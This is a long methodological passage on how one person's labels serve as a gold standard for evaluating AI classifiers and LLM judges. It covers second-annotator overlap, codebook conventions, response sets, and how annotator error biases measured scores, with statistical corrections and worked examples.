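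Suppose the employee is the expert, and a temporary worker and the tool both label 100 of her letters:

| | Temporary worker matches her | Temporary worker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tool matches her | 74 | 12 |
| Tool does not | 6 | 8 |

The tool does at least as well as the temporary worker on every letter except the six that only the worker got right, so its score is 0.94. The worker does at least as well as the tool on all but 12, for a score of 0.88. The test then subtracts an allowance, ε, from the worker's score because people cost more than software, and checks whether the tool's score is significantly higher than the result. It is when ε is 0.1 (*t* = −3.8), but not when ε is zero (*t* = −1.4). If there are several non-experts, the tool has to beat at least half of them, after a correction for multiple tests.

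This helps the retailer decide who should label the remaining letters, but it does not test the employee's own labels. If she labels each letter by whichever complaint comes first, a tool with the same habit will score higher than a temporary worker who reads the letters more sensibly. Comparing the non-experts' labels with each other, as well as with hers, can still reveal such a habit.

Weak annotators also make the standard test less reliable. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, adding categories made it easier for the model to pass when people's labels were noisy. They advise researchers to report how well the people agreed and to trust the result less when agreement was low. Passing the test with annotators like Mao's would therefore be weak evidence in a model's favor.

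### Labelling only part of the material twice

A second annotator can also label a random part of the gold standard. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) examined how models respond when a user challenges their answer. One expert labelled 320 responses on four aspects, such as whether the model kept its claim and whether it referred the user to someone else. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's or the LLM judge's labels. The two experts agreed on 77.5% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.58.

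The experts could usually tell whether the model had kept or dropped its claim, but they had more trouble judging how far it had changed. Across the 100 responses, kappa for what happened to the claim was 0.54 with four categories (maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced) and 0.67 when the researchers merged these into keeping and dropping the claim.

The second set of labels also exposed a problem with the judge. The judge matched the first expert's four-way label for the claim on 70.9% of all 320 responses, but on only 44.9% of the responses where both experts agreed, which should be easier. With the merged categories, the latter figure rose to 85.2%. Alnasser and colleagues sensibly advise more caution about the fine distinctions than about whether the model kept its claim.

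The subset that a second person labels has to be large enough to be informative. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) checked an LLM judge that decides whether a model has correctly turned a written rule into a workflow for a customer contact centre. Two authors labelled 100 items between them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 22 of the items had a label from both. They agreed on 20 of the 22 (90.9%), for a kappa of 0.82.

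The usual way to put a margin of error around a percentage breaks down here, because it gives a range of 79% to 103%. The Wilson interval, which Iyer and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, cannot go above 100%. If *p* is the observed agreement, *n* the number of items and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

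The 95% confidence interval for 20 matches out of 22 is about 72% to 97%. The annotators used the two labels about equally often, so chance agreement was about 50%, and the interval corresponds to kappas from roughly 0.44 to 0.95. The data are therefore consistent with anything from mediocre to nearly perfect agreement. Both annotators also helped write the paper, so they may have shared an understanding of the task that an outsider would lack. Iyer and colleagues fairly describe the exercise as a consistency check.

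Larger overlaps narrow the range, at a diminishing rate:

| Items labelled twice | Matches | 95% interval for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20 | 72% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

For many projects, 100 items would be a reasonable compromise. That is enough to tell good agreement from poor, but not to compare two codebooks whose agreement scores differ by only a few points. It is also too few for a rare category. If one letter in twenty reports a safety hazard, 100 random letters will contain about five, so the second annotator should label extra letters from that category.

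The intervals assume that each item is a separate test of the annotators. Ten of Tan's articles would supply about 200 effect sizes, but an annotator who misunderstands how one article reports its results may get 20 of them wrong. An interval that accounted for this would be much wider than the table's interval for 200 items. Labeling four effect sizes from each of the 52 articles would give a better estimate with about the same number of labels, though the second annotator would have to work through 52 articles instead of ten.

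## How far a fixed taxonomy and explicit rules reduce ambiguity

A good taxonomy and codebook can prevent some disagreements that comparing two people's labels would reveal only after both had done the work. This matters most when a project has one annotator, because there is no second set of labels to compare. A rule can prevent disagreement by helping the annotator find the right answer or by telling her which of several reasonable answers to give, and the finished labels look equally consistent in both cases.

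### A hard item before and after a rule

Suppose the retailer's tool also writes a short summary of each letter, and the employee labels the errors in the summaries using four categories:

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The summary states something that the letter denies |
| Addition | The summary states something that the letter neither states nor denies |
| Omission | The summary leaves out something the letter says about the problem or the customer's request |
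| Other | Any other error, such as garbled wording |

A customer writes, "The lid is cracked. I think the courier dropped the box." The summary reads, "The courier dropped the box and cracked the lid." Presenting the customer's guess as a fact is clearly an error, but the definitions don't determine which kind. The employee could call it an addition, because the customer never states as fact that the courier dropped anything, or an omission, because the summary leaves out "I think." A colleague might even call it a contradiction, because the customer denied being certain by writing "I think."

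The retailer now adds a codebook rule that a summary presenting a customer's guess as a fact should be labeled an addition. Anyone who reads the rule will choose "addition", so agreement on such summaries should be close to perfect. But nobody has learned anything new about the letter or the summary, because the rule settles the label by convention. People would have agreed just as well if the rule had specified "omission".

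Such conventions can change what an evaluation finds. For example, a tool might make 100 errors: 30 clear additions, 40 clear omissions, 20 guesses presented as facts and 10 others. The retailer's rule counts the guesses as additions, which makes additions the most common error (50, against 40 omissions). If the guesses were counted as omissions instead, omissions would be the most common (60, against 30 additions). The total is 100 either way, so it is safer to rely on than the breakdown unless the retailer publishes the rule.

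### What the other rules in a codebook do

Categories are exclusive if no item fits more than one, and exhaustive if every item fits at least one. The "other" category makes the retailer's taxonomy exhaustive. The summary about the courier fits more than one category, so the categories as defined are not exclusive, even if their author intended them to be.

One remedy is to fix the order of decisions. Under the codebook, the employee first checks whether the letter contradicts the summary, then whether the summary adds something that isn't in the letter, then whether it omits something, and stops at the first "yes". The courier summary is therefore labelled an addition. It would be labelled an omission if the codebook put omissions before additions, so the order is also a convention. It makes sense to put the most harmful kind of error first, because errors that fit more than one category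 will be counted under the earliest one.

A codebook also has to define the unit, or what counts as one item. If a summary wrongly says that the courier dropped the box and apologised, one person may count one error and another two. Even specialists can find this difficult. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who surveyed how researchers report annotation, defined their unit as a set of annotators following the same instructions on the same data. Counting the units in a paper was still so hard that they kept only 41 of the 61 papers chosen for their test set. They dropped papers where a third annotator could not settle the number, and complex papers with more than three units. Their agreement figures therefore come from the papers where the unit was clearest.

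A rule to count only what is stated stops annotators from filling gaps with their own assumptions. Annotators using the codebook in the same survey must "refrain from inferring values", so if a paper does not give an agreement figure, they record it as missing even if they could work it out. In the retailer's case, the employee could not accept the summary on the grounds that cracked lids usually mean a dropped box. However, the labels then describe what a document says, which may be less than what happened.

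Annotators can use a default answer for cases that remain in doubt. If a paper did not report where its annotators came from, Kunilovskaya's annotators had to answer "no" when asked whether the study screened its online workers. Defaults improve agreement because everyone resolves doubt in the same direction, but they also introduce a bias. If the retailer's default is "no error", every doubtful summary improves the tool's score.

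An "unclear" option lets annotators record doubt. But people differ in how readily they use it, and someone still has to decide how to score the tool on the unclear items. Leaving them out makes the test easier. Similarly, Abdelwahab's classifier was not tested on the passages on which four annotators disagreed most.

### Categories that are exclusive only on paper

Many items can fit several categories even when experts designed the categories to be exclusive. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a taxonomy for sorting sentences in sales documents by what they offer a buyer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, or no persuasive value. Domain experts had broken each of the first three categories into three yes-or-no questions. The researchers put these nine questions to five language models for about 4,700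 sentences. By the models' answers, 1,951 sentences fit at least one category, and 870 of those (44.6%) fit two or more.

That figure is on the high side because a single "yes" from one model to one of the three questions was enough to trigger a category. But five procurement experts who labelled 389 of the sentences directly also had trouble telling the categories apart. They split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the sentences that had triggered any category, compared with about 15% to 17% for the other two pairs. The models' answers overlapped most between the same two categories.

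One sentence in the study describes a platform that automates data processing so that a team can concentrate on strategy. A reader could classify the sentence under performance because automation saves labour, or under user experience because people enjoy their jobs more without the drudgery. Rair and colleagues add a third reading, that automation helps a company comply with its data policies by preventing human error.

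They separate this problem from unclear wording. One of the nine questions asked about mandatory requirements without saying whether "mandatory" meant required by law, by contract or in practice, and the models often split almost evenly on it. A better definition could fix that. Annotators can agree on every benefit in the automation sentence and still choose different labels, because nobody has told them which benefit takes priority. Annotators need a tie-breaking rule or permission to give several labels. More examples of each category would probably not help much.

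### Comparing looser and tighter instructions

How tight a project's instructions should be depends on its purpose. Rair and colleagues build on work by Röttger and colleagues (2022), who distinguish descriptive instructions from prescriptive ones. Descriptive instructions leave room for annotators' judgement so that the labels show how people differ. Prescriptive instructions impose one interpretation so that the labels are consistent. A single annotator's labels can't show how people differ, and under loose instructions they record one person's opinion even though they are presented as a standard. A single-annotator gold standard therefore needs prescriptive instructions to be of much use to others.

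Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested how well models understand web attack payloads, the text that attackers insert into requests to a website. Three security specialists labelled the payloads for the gold standard. The specialists' agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. In the first round, kappa for the part of the task concerning an attack's intent was only between 0.22 and 0.41. The researchers then tightened the instructions by adding anchors, fixed reference points for scoring accuracy, completeness and attention to context. When the specialists labelled the payloads again, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.65.

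The anchors probably explain some of the improvement, but the specialists had also had more practice, and no comparison group relabelled the payloads without anchors. The first-round severity ratings are a better hint that the original scale was the problem. The same three people had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.80 when they rated how severe each attack was, so general carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement on the other question.

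After the specialists received feedback and discussed their differences in a further round, kappa reached 0.93 to 0.97. Sun and colleagues rightly do not treat this as independent evidence of reliability. If two people label letters by tossing coins and then talk until they agree, their final kappa will be 1. It will be the same whether one persuaded the other with good reasons or was merely more senior or more stubborn. Discussion can improve labels, but evidence of reliability has to come from labels that people gave before they talked, or from new items that they label separately afterwards.

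Sun and colleagues instead rely on a fourth expert, who checked 200 of the payloads. The expert's severity ratings had a kappa of 0.82 with the agreed labels. The intent scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.854, where 1 means perfect agreement between numerical scores. These figures are lower than the 0.97, but they are better evidence if the expert scored the payloads without seeing the agreed labels.

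*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) also shows how hard it can be to tell which change improved agreement. Online workers compared instructions written by a language model with a reference version from the web and judged whether the model's version contained a critical failure, meaning one that would stop the reader from achieving the goal. In one case, the model's instructions for selling a share of an apartment left out a compulsory 30-day wait, which counts as a critical failure, while putting a different message on a gift would not count as one.

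In early pilots, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.273. Many workers treated every difference from the reference as critical, while others missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. Chang and colleagues rewrote the training materials several times and added examples of where the boundary lay. For the final round, they gave candidates a short test and chose the three who understood the task best. Alpha rose to 0.593 on 200 new judgements per person.

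The instructions and the annotators changed together, so part of the gain may be due to choosing people who already read the definition the way its authors did. The alpha of 0.593 measures agreement on whether an item contains any critical failure. When the three annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha in the same round was 0.307, hardly above the pilot figure. The comparison therefore depends on the pilot figure also measuring agreement on the yes-or-no question.

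A single-annotator project that hires the candidate who does best on its own screening test will get someone who follows the codebook well but is unlikely to notice where it would confuse everyone else.

### Writing down what the searcher wanted

An item may lack context even when the instructions are clear. In tests of search engines, for example, people who want different things can type the same short query. Older test collections supplied a description and a longer narrative explaining what the searcher was looking for, but many newer ones supply only the query.

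For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), eight researchers in the field relabelled part of a 2019 collection that has no descriptions, with two researchers assigned to each query. The overlap between the documents that different annotators marked as relevant was 0.15, compared with 0.36 in an older study whose annotators had both descriptions and narratives. The missing narratives are an obvious possible explanation, but the new annotators also chose among four grades of relevance instead of two and judged short passages instead of full news articles.

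Parry and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the description. Each annotator had written their own narrative for every query they judged, describing what they thought the searcher wanted. The researchers picked three queries, one each with low, medium and high agreement. They then fixed the narratives, giving half the annotators one version and half the other.

This design can show whether people disagree because they guess differently about what the searcher wanted or because they apply the same narrative differently to the documents. Ordinary agreement figures combine the two. If people with the same narrative agree and people with different narratives don't, the cause is guessing, and a written description would resolve it. Disagreement among people with the same narrative points to trouble applying it. Three queries are too few to estimate how common each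 case is, but other projects could copy the method with few resources.

Before labelling, a lone annotator could write two or three sentences on what she takes each category to be for. These notes would let a colleague spot an unusual interpretation without relabelling anything, though they wouldn't make her interpretation correct. In Parry's collection, the choice of annotator had little effect on which search systems ranked highest, but it could change each system's score.

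### Stated facts and interpretations

Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured agreement separately for each detail that their annotators recorded. The annotators followed one codebook with definitions, examples and coding rules for every detail, and had discussed pilot examples at length. The results still varied enormously:

| What annotators recorded about each annotation task | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
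|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper gives the annotators' ages | 98.6% | 0.949 |
| How specifically it gives the rate of pay | 95.8% | 0.909 |
| The agreement figure it reports | 93.0% | 0.897 |
| Whether annotators received training | 83.1% | 0.625 |
| Where annotators came from | 66.2% | 0.518 |
| The total number of items labelled | 49.3% | 0.453 |
| The annotators' level of expertise | 52.1% | 0.353 |
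| Whether usable guidelines are available | 66.2% | 0.328 |
| Whether researchers filtered the labels afterwards | 66.2% | 0.194 |

Papers usually either state the details in the top rows explicitly or omit them. The lower rows mostly require interpretation. For guidelines, annotators had to answer "yes" only if someone could "realistically repeat the annotation" with the released materials. This rule is sensible, but two careful people can disagree about what is realistic. For expertise, annotators had to distinguish specialised knowledge from "some relevant background", and a doctoral student could have either.

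Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to papers that describe their methods incompletely or ambiguously. This is probably true, and it limits what any codebook can achieve, because a rule can specify how to label a vague sentence but can't recover its intended meaning.

The total number of items is an exception, because annotators recorded the same figure less than half the time even though it is a plain number. A paper may mention several totals, such as the items collected, the items left after cleaning and the individual judgements, and the codebook gives little guidance on which to choose. Tan and colleagues faced a similar choice when they recorded sample sizes, and their rule was to use the final number analysed. A rule of this kind should help.

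### What fine categories cost

Finer categories give more information but create more boundaries for people to disagree about. Gans Combe (2026), in *Marginal utility as a resource-allocation rule for sovereign document AI*, measured this on 50 scanned documents from uranium exploration. The taxonomy has six broad classes, such as geological map, geophysical survey and basemap, which divide into 26 narrow ones. Three specialists labelled the documents separately, without seeing the labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model under test. All three had the same written guide with definitions and decision rules.

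| | Broad classes | Narrow classes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Documents on which all three agreed | 46 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Model's agreement with annotator A | 84% | 48% |
| Model's agreement with annotator B | 80% | 74% |
| Model's agreement with annotator C | 84% | 42% |

The choice of annotator for the gold standard hardly matters with the broad classes, but with the narrow ones, a single-annotator study could have reported an accuracy of 42% or 74% for the same model on the same documents, depending on whose labels it used. Annotators A and C gave the same narrow label to 86% of the documents, while B matched each of them on about 60%. B may have misread the guide or may have followed it better than the other two, and a majority vote among the three can't determine which.

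The catch-all classes that make a taxonomy exhaustive caused much of the ambiguity. In an earlier audit of the same 50 documents, the model chose the right broad class but the wrong narrow one 18 times. In 14 of these cases, either the model or the auditors had chosen an "other" class. For example, a location map could reasonably go under "location map" or "other basemap".

One rule about location maps also changed the model's score on the broad classes. The model's answers matched the original labels from the industrial partner's experts on 92% of the documents. The experts had given several documents the narrow label "location map" but had put them in broad classes such as "geological map". The revised labels put every location map under "basemap", where the taxonomy places it, and the match fell to 82%. Applying this rule alone to the original labels reproduces the drop exactly. The rule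 is reasonable, since a narrow class should belong to its own broad class, but the model's answers had not changed. Whether the ten-point drop reflects model error depends partly on whether the model's prompt contained the rule.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Two annotators judged whether a passage of evidence supported a scientific claim, refuted it or was insufficient to settle it, with two further options for ambiguous and unreadable cases. They agreed on 94.4% of the 250 pairs of claim and passage (kappa 0.732). For the 215 pairs that both labelled "insufficient", they also recorded how the evidence fell short, for example by covering only the broad topic or supporting only part of the claim. They agreed on the shortcoming in only 54.9% of these pairs (kappa 0.363).

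Qiu and colleagues calculated these figures before the annotators discussed anything. Their main results depend only on a coarser distinction between hard and easy cases of insufficient evidence. In 82 of the 97 disagreements about the finer types, the annotators chose types on the same side of that distinction. When the researchers merged the finer types into hard and easy, agreement rose to 93.0% and kappa to 0.714, without any new labelling.

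Some of that rise is automatic. Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, because labels that matched before still match afterward. Kappa is a fairer measure because it corrects for chance agreement, which merging usually raises too. Here, kappa nearly doubled. Merging also helped, though less, in Alnasser's study, where the experts had trouble saying how far a model had changed its claim.

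An annotator can therefore record fine labels and report the tool's score at both the fine and the coarse level. If the retailer's employee separates "cracked in transit" from "cracked in the factory", readers need not rely on the distinction unless a second annotator later shows that people can draw it consistently. Recovering fine categories from coarse labels would mean reading the letters again. Coarse categories can also be too broad to be useful. Even if annotators mostly agree that "something is wrong with the kettle", the retailer still doesn't know whether to call the courier or the factory.

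### When a rule answers an easier question

Projects that want high agreement have a reason to replace a difficult question with one that has a clearer answer. Kunilovskaya's codebook includes a question about whether annotators were native speakers of the language they labelled. Few papers state this directly, and coders following the codebook infer it when a paper reports an ethnicity that matches the language. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but someone can belong to an ethnic group and not speak its language. The labels then record only a clue about proficiency, and a reader who sees only the column heading will take them for a direct record of it.

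Chang and colleagues made a more defensible substitution. Nobody could try out thousands of procedures, from glazing nuts to selling an apartment, so annotators judged whether each one departed seriously from a reference. The researchers call this a practical proxy and tell annotators not to penalise valid alternatives. But if the reference is wrong, a correct procedure can be marked as a failure. GPT-4.1 classified 96.6% of the references as reasonably achieving their goals. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single model, which the researchers had also used to help prepare the references.

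A team can catch such substitutions by giving about 20 items to someone who will use the results but has never seen the codebook. That person answers the original question in their own words, and the team compares the answers with the labels. If the head of customer service says a letter is about a refund but its label is "delivery", the team should find out which rule produced the label. Rules that keep labels consistent will produce a few mismatches, but many mismatches mean the codebook doesn't measure what the team set out to measure.

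### Forcing a single answer

Most taxonomies require one label per item, even when the annotator thinks two are correct. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a response set, in which the annotator selects every reasonable label. They call a task underspecified when it offers fewer options than possible response sets. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible sets: "yes", "no" and both. Adding a "maybe" option for cases where both are reasonable fixes this.

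That repair works less well with more categories. With four categories, there are 15 possible sets, and a single "unclear" option doesn't record which set the annotator had in mind. The courier summary would get the same label as an illegible letter. If she can select both "addition" and "omission" for the summary, the label records which categories she meant.

Guerdan and colleagues express the problem as a formula. For a given item,

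*O* = *F*(*E*θ*)

Here θ* describes which response sets people would give after careful thought, *E* adds their mistakes, *F* describes how they pick one label from a set, and *O* is the distribution of labels that researchers see. Suppose 30% of people think a letter definitely reports a hazard, 30% think it definitely does not, and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If nobody makes mistakes and nine in ten of that last group choose "yes", 66% of the labels will be "yes". If only one in ten do, 34% will be, so the majority label changes even though nobody's view of the letter has.

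With one annotator, the tool's score depends on how she habitually resolves doubtful cases. Suppose she labels 100 letters, of which 10 clearly report a hazard, 80 clearly don't, and 10 could go either way. She is cautious and marks the doubtful ones "yes", while the tool marks them "no". The tool matches her on 90 letters, but its recall is only 50%, because it finds 10 of the 20 letters she marked "yes". If she had recorded a response set for each letter, listing every answer she considered acceptable, all 100 of the tool's answers would have counted as correct.

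Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models as judges of whether text was toxic. They chose the best judge first by the usual method, which compares a model's forced choices with people's, and then by methods that allow for several reasonable answers. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the other. The result covers one dataset and five models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks. The formula allows for people who read an item differently, but it assumes that they all make mistakes at the same rate and choose between reasonable labels in the same way. The second assumption fails if the employee marks doubtful letters "yes" and a colleague marks them "no".

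Response sets take little extra effort. The employee marks her preferred label and any other she could defend, and the retailer calculates two scores. If the tool matches her preferred label on 430 of 500 letters and a defensible alternative on another 25, it scores 86% on the strict count and 91% on the lenient one. An annotator who accepts almost anything will inflate every tool's lenient score. The lenient score also misses ambiguity that the annotator doesn't notice. For example, someone who has always taken "main complaint" to mean the first one will confidently select a single label.

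### When the tool has the same codebook

Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave their language models and human annotators the same taxonomy, with permitted answers and decision rules for each field. The best model matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, and two people matched each other 79.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the model could apply the scheme about as well as a person, but not that the scheme captures how well researchers document their work. A person and a model that both follow a rule to infer language proficiency from ethnicity will agree on every mistake the rule produces.

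The model also tended to have trouble where people did. Its alpha was 0.858 for whether papers gave annotators' ages, but 0.399 for expertise and 0.433 for whether usable guidelines were available. Giving the model the rules did not make vague categories precise. Even near-perfect consistency would not have proved that the definitions were clear. Mao's judge, for example, repeated its own labels reliably only until the category names were removed.

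If a company wants to know whether the tool's labels capture what its customers' letters mean, and not just whether they follow the codebook, it needs at least some labels from someone who knows the customers and has not read the rules.

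## What annotator error does to a measured score

Blinding, clear rules and repeat labelling reduce an annotator's errors, but some will remain, and they alter the score of every tool compared with her labels. The size of the effect depends on how many errors remain and whether the tool makes the same ones. To calculate it, we assume for now that every item has one correct label, even if nobody knows what it is.

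### How far the score can be from the truth

The retailer's tool matched the employee on 430 of 500 letters, or 86%. Suppose she mislabelled 25 of the 500 (5%). On the other 475, the tool is right exactly when it matches her, so only the 25 mislabelled letters can make its accuracy differ from its score. If the tool got all 25 right, it matched her on none of them, so it was right about those 25 as well as the 430 matches, or 455 letters in total (91%). If it repeated her mistake on all 25, then 25 of the 430 matches were wrong, and it was right about only 405 letters (81%).

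In general, if the annotator is wrong on a share *e* of the items,

|true accuracy − measured agreement| ≤ *e*

This bound holds for any number of categories and any cause of the mistakes. However, *e* has to be estimated from something other than the gold standard. Self-agreement isn't enough, because it misses the mistakes an annotator makes consistently. A retailer with no good estimate of *e* can still report the range of possible true accuracy for several values. The tool's true accuracy is between 84% and 88% if the employee mislabelled 2% of the letters, and between 76% and 96% if she mislabelled 10%.

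The possible discrepancy doubles when two tools are compared, because the same mistakes can raise one tool's score and lower the other's. If 5% of the letters are mislabelled, the true gap can differ from the measured gap by up to 10 points. But letters on which both tools give the same answer can't affect the gap, because the tools are either both right or both wrong. Someone who only wants to know which tool is better can therefore recheck just the letters on which the two disagree. A correction there can favour either tool, so this check avoids the bias of rereading only the letters on which one tool disagreed with the annotator.

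### When the tool's errors are unrelated to the annotator's

The bound allows for the worst case. A more precise answer is possible if the tool is no more likely to be wrong on the letters the employee mislabels than on any others. Take the yes-or-no question of whether a letter reports a safety hazard, and let *a* be the tool's accuracy and *q* the annotator's. They match when both are right, which happens with probability *aq*. They also match when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. So

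agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *a*(2*q* − 1)

| Tool's true accuracy | Score if the annotator is 95% accurate | Score if the annotator is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a 90% accurate annotator, a perfect tool scores 90%. The factor 2*q* − 1 is 0.8, so every gap between tools shrinks by a fifth, though the better tool still scores higher on average. A score of 86% could come from a 95% accurate tool and a 90% accurate annotator, or the reverse, or from an 86% accurate tool and an annotator who made no mistakes.

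Gaps shrink a little less when there are more categories, because two people who are both wrong will often choose different wrong labels. With five categories and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, gaps shrink by an eighth instead of a fifth.

Smaller gaps are harder to detect, so annotator error also increases the number of labels an evaluation needs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the margin of error when researchers know the annotator's error rates and correct for them. By that formula, measuring a 95% accurate tool to the same margin of error takes about four times as many labels from a 90% accurate annotator as from a perfect one.

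Annotator error can lower measured precision and recall much more than it lowers agreement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters report a hazard, and the employee correctly labels 90% of those letters and 90% of the rest. She marks 45 of the 50 hazard letters "yes", but also 95 of the 950 others. A perfect tool flags exactly the 50 hazard letters. It matches 45 of her 140 "yes" labels, so its measured recall is 32% and its F1 is 0.47, even though it agrees with her on 90% of the letters.

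*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes this effect in medicine. If researchers wrongly assume that the standard test never gives false alarms, they will overestimate how many cases the new test misses. In the paper's example, an early version of the single-annotator gold standard, treating one physician's diagnosis as correct makes a computer's diagnoses seem less accurate than they are.

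### When the tool repeats the annotator's errors

Errors are often related in practice. A letter that confuses the employee may well confuse the tool, and both may follow the same bad rule. Imagine 100 yes-or-no items, of which the annotator has mislabelled 10, and two tools:

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 90 correctly labelled items | 9 | 6 |
| Errors on the 10 mislabelled items | 1 | 6 |
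| True accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Matches on the correctly labelled items | 81 | 84 |
| Matches on the mislabelled items | 1 | 6 |
| Measured score | 82% | 90% |

Tool X is right about nine of the mislabelled items and loses a point for each. Tool Y repeats the annotator's answer on six of them and gains a point for each. Tool Y therefore scores 8 points higher than tool X, although it is the worse tool, and its score is higher than its true accuracy. Labelling 10,000 items wouldn't help, because with the same proportions tool Y would still score 8 points higher, and the result would look far more certain.

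A tool could come to resemble tool Y if its developers adjusted the prompt until the tool's output matched the annotator's earlier labels. A tool that copied all her labels, including her errors, would score 100%, while a perfect tool would score 90%. So a score against one person's labels can't show that a tool is better than that person.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a new test against an older one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalysed data on a widely used Covid antigen test. In the study behind its emergency approval, the test missed 15.4% of people who had tested positive by PCR. But PCR misses some infections too. If PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives, and the antigen test misses everyone PCR misses, then the antigen test finds 0.846 × 0.9 = 76.1% of infections and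 misses 23.9%. Allowing for infections that only the antigen test caught, Obradović estimates that it missed 20% to 23.9% of infections, compared with the published 15.4%.

If the errors had been unrelated, the new test would have looked worse than it was. The direction of a score's bias therefore depends on how the errors are related, which researchers can't observe without knowing the correct answers.

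### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often an annotator makes each kind of mistake, they can correct a rate calculated from her labels. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the correction for medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

Let θ be the true share of letters that report a hazard. Let *s* be the annotator's sensitivity, which is the share of real hazards that she marks "yes", and let *f* be her false-positive rate, the share of harmless letters that she marks "yes". The total share she marks "yes" is

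*r* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The employee in the recall example marked 14% of the letters "yes", with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. The correction gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05, the true share. This works only because we know her error rates, and for rare categories the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the retailer believed that *f* was 0.12, it would get 2.6%, and at 0.15 it would get a negative number.

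To estimate *f*, the retailer could have a panel settle the correct label for some letters and see how many of the harmless ones she had marked "yes". If she had marked 10 out of 100, the uncertainty about *f* alone would put a margin of about 7 points on either side of the 5% estimate. Having her label more letters would not reduce that margin. Choi and colleagues make the same point about auditing models, where uncertainty about the human labels can eventually matter more than the number of outputs checked.

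*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, it based one of the LLM judge's error rates on three human labels. With so few labels, three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, so the human labels probably made the judge look more accurate than it was.

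The same correction applies to output grading, where θ is the share of outputs that are correct and *r* is the share that the grader accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for LLM judges. In one of the paper's examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It would give a 50% accurate model a score of 60% and a 95% accurate model a score of 87%, so a 45-point difference would shrink to 27 points. Only a 75% accurate model would get the right score, because the judge would then wrongly accept as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

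Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. Their method treats the human labels as the truth and assumes that people agree or have settled their disagreements. If one employee supplies those labels, the correction recovers the score she would have given, including her mistakes. For example, if a tool is right 80% of the time and she accurately grades 90% of its correct outputs and 90% of its incorrect ones, she will accept 74% of all outputs. A judge calibrated to her labels will also give about 74%, and adding thousands of its verdicts will only narrow the margin of error around that number.

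Prediction-powered inference, another popular method, has the same limitation. Guerdan and colleagues point out that it treats a single human rating per item as the gold label. In its simplest form, the method takes the judge's average score on all the outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the outputs that people labelled.

A correction can also fail when a grader's error rates depend on whose output it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges grade two models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Because the correct answers were known, he could check the results. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, put it well behind:

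| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

This is a real case of the reversal in the example of tools X and Y, and a second judge also reversed the order. The usual correction made things worse because the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. Biology was the worse of the two subjects Fiedler examined in detail,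 so reversals on this scale may be unusual. Still, a human grader's error rates could also differ between tools, for instance if one tool's mistakes are harder to spot.

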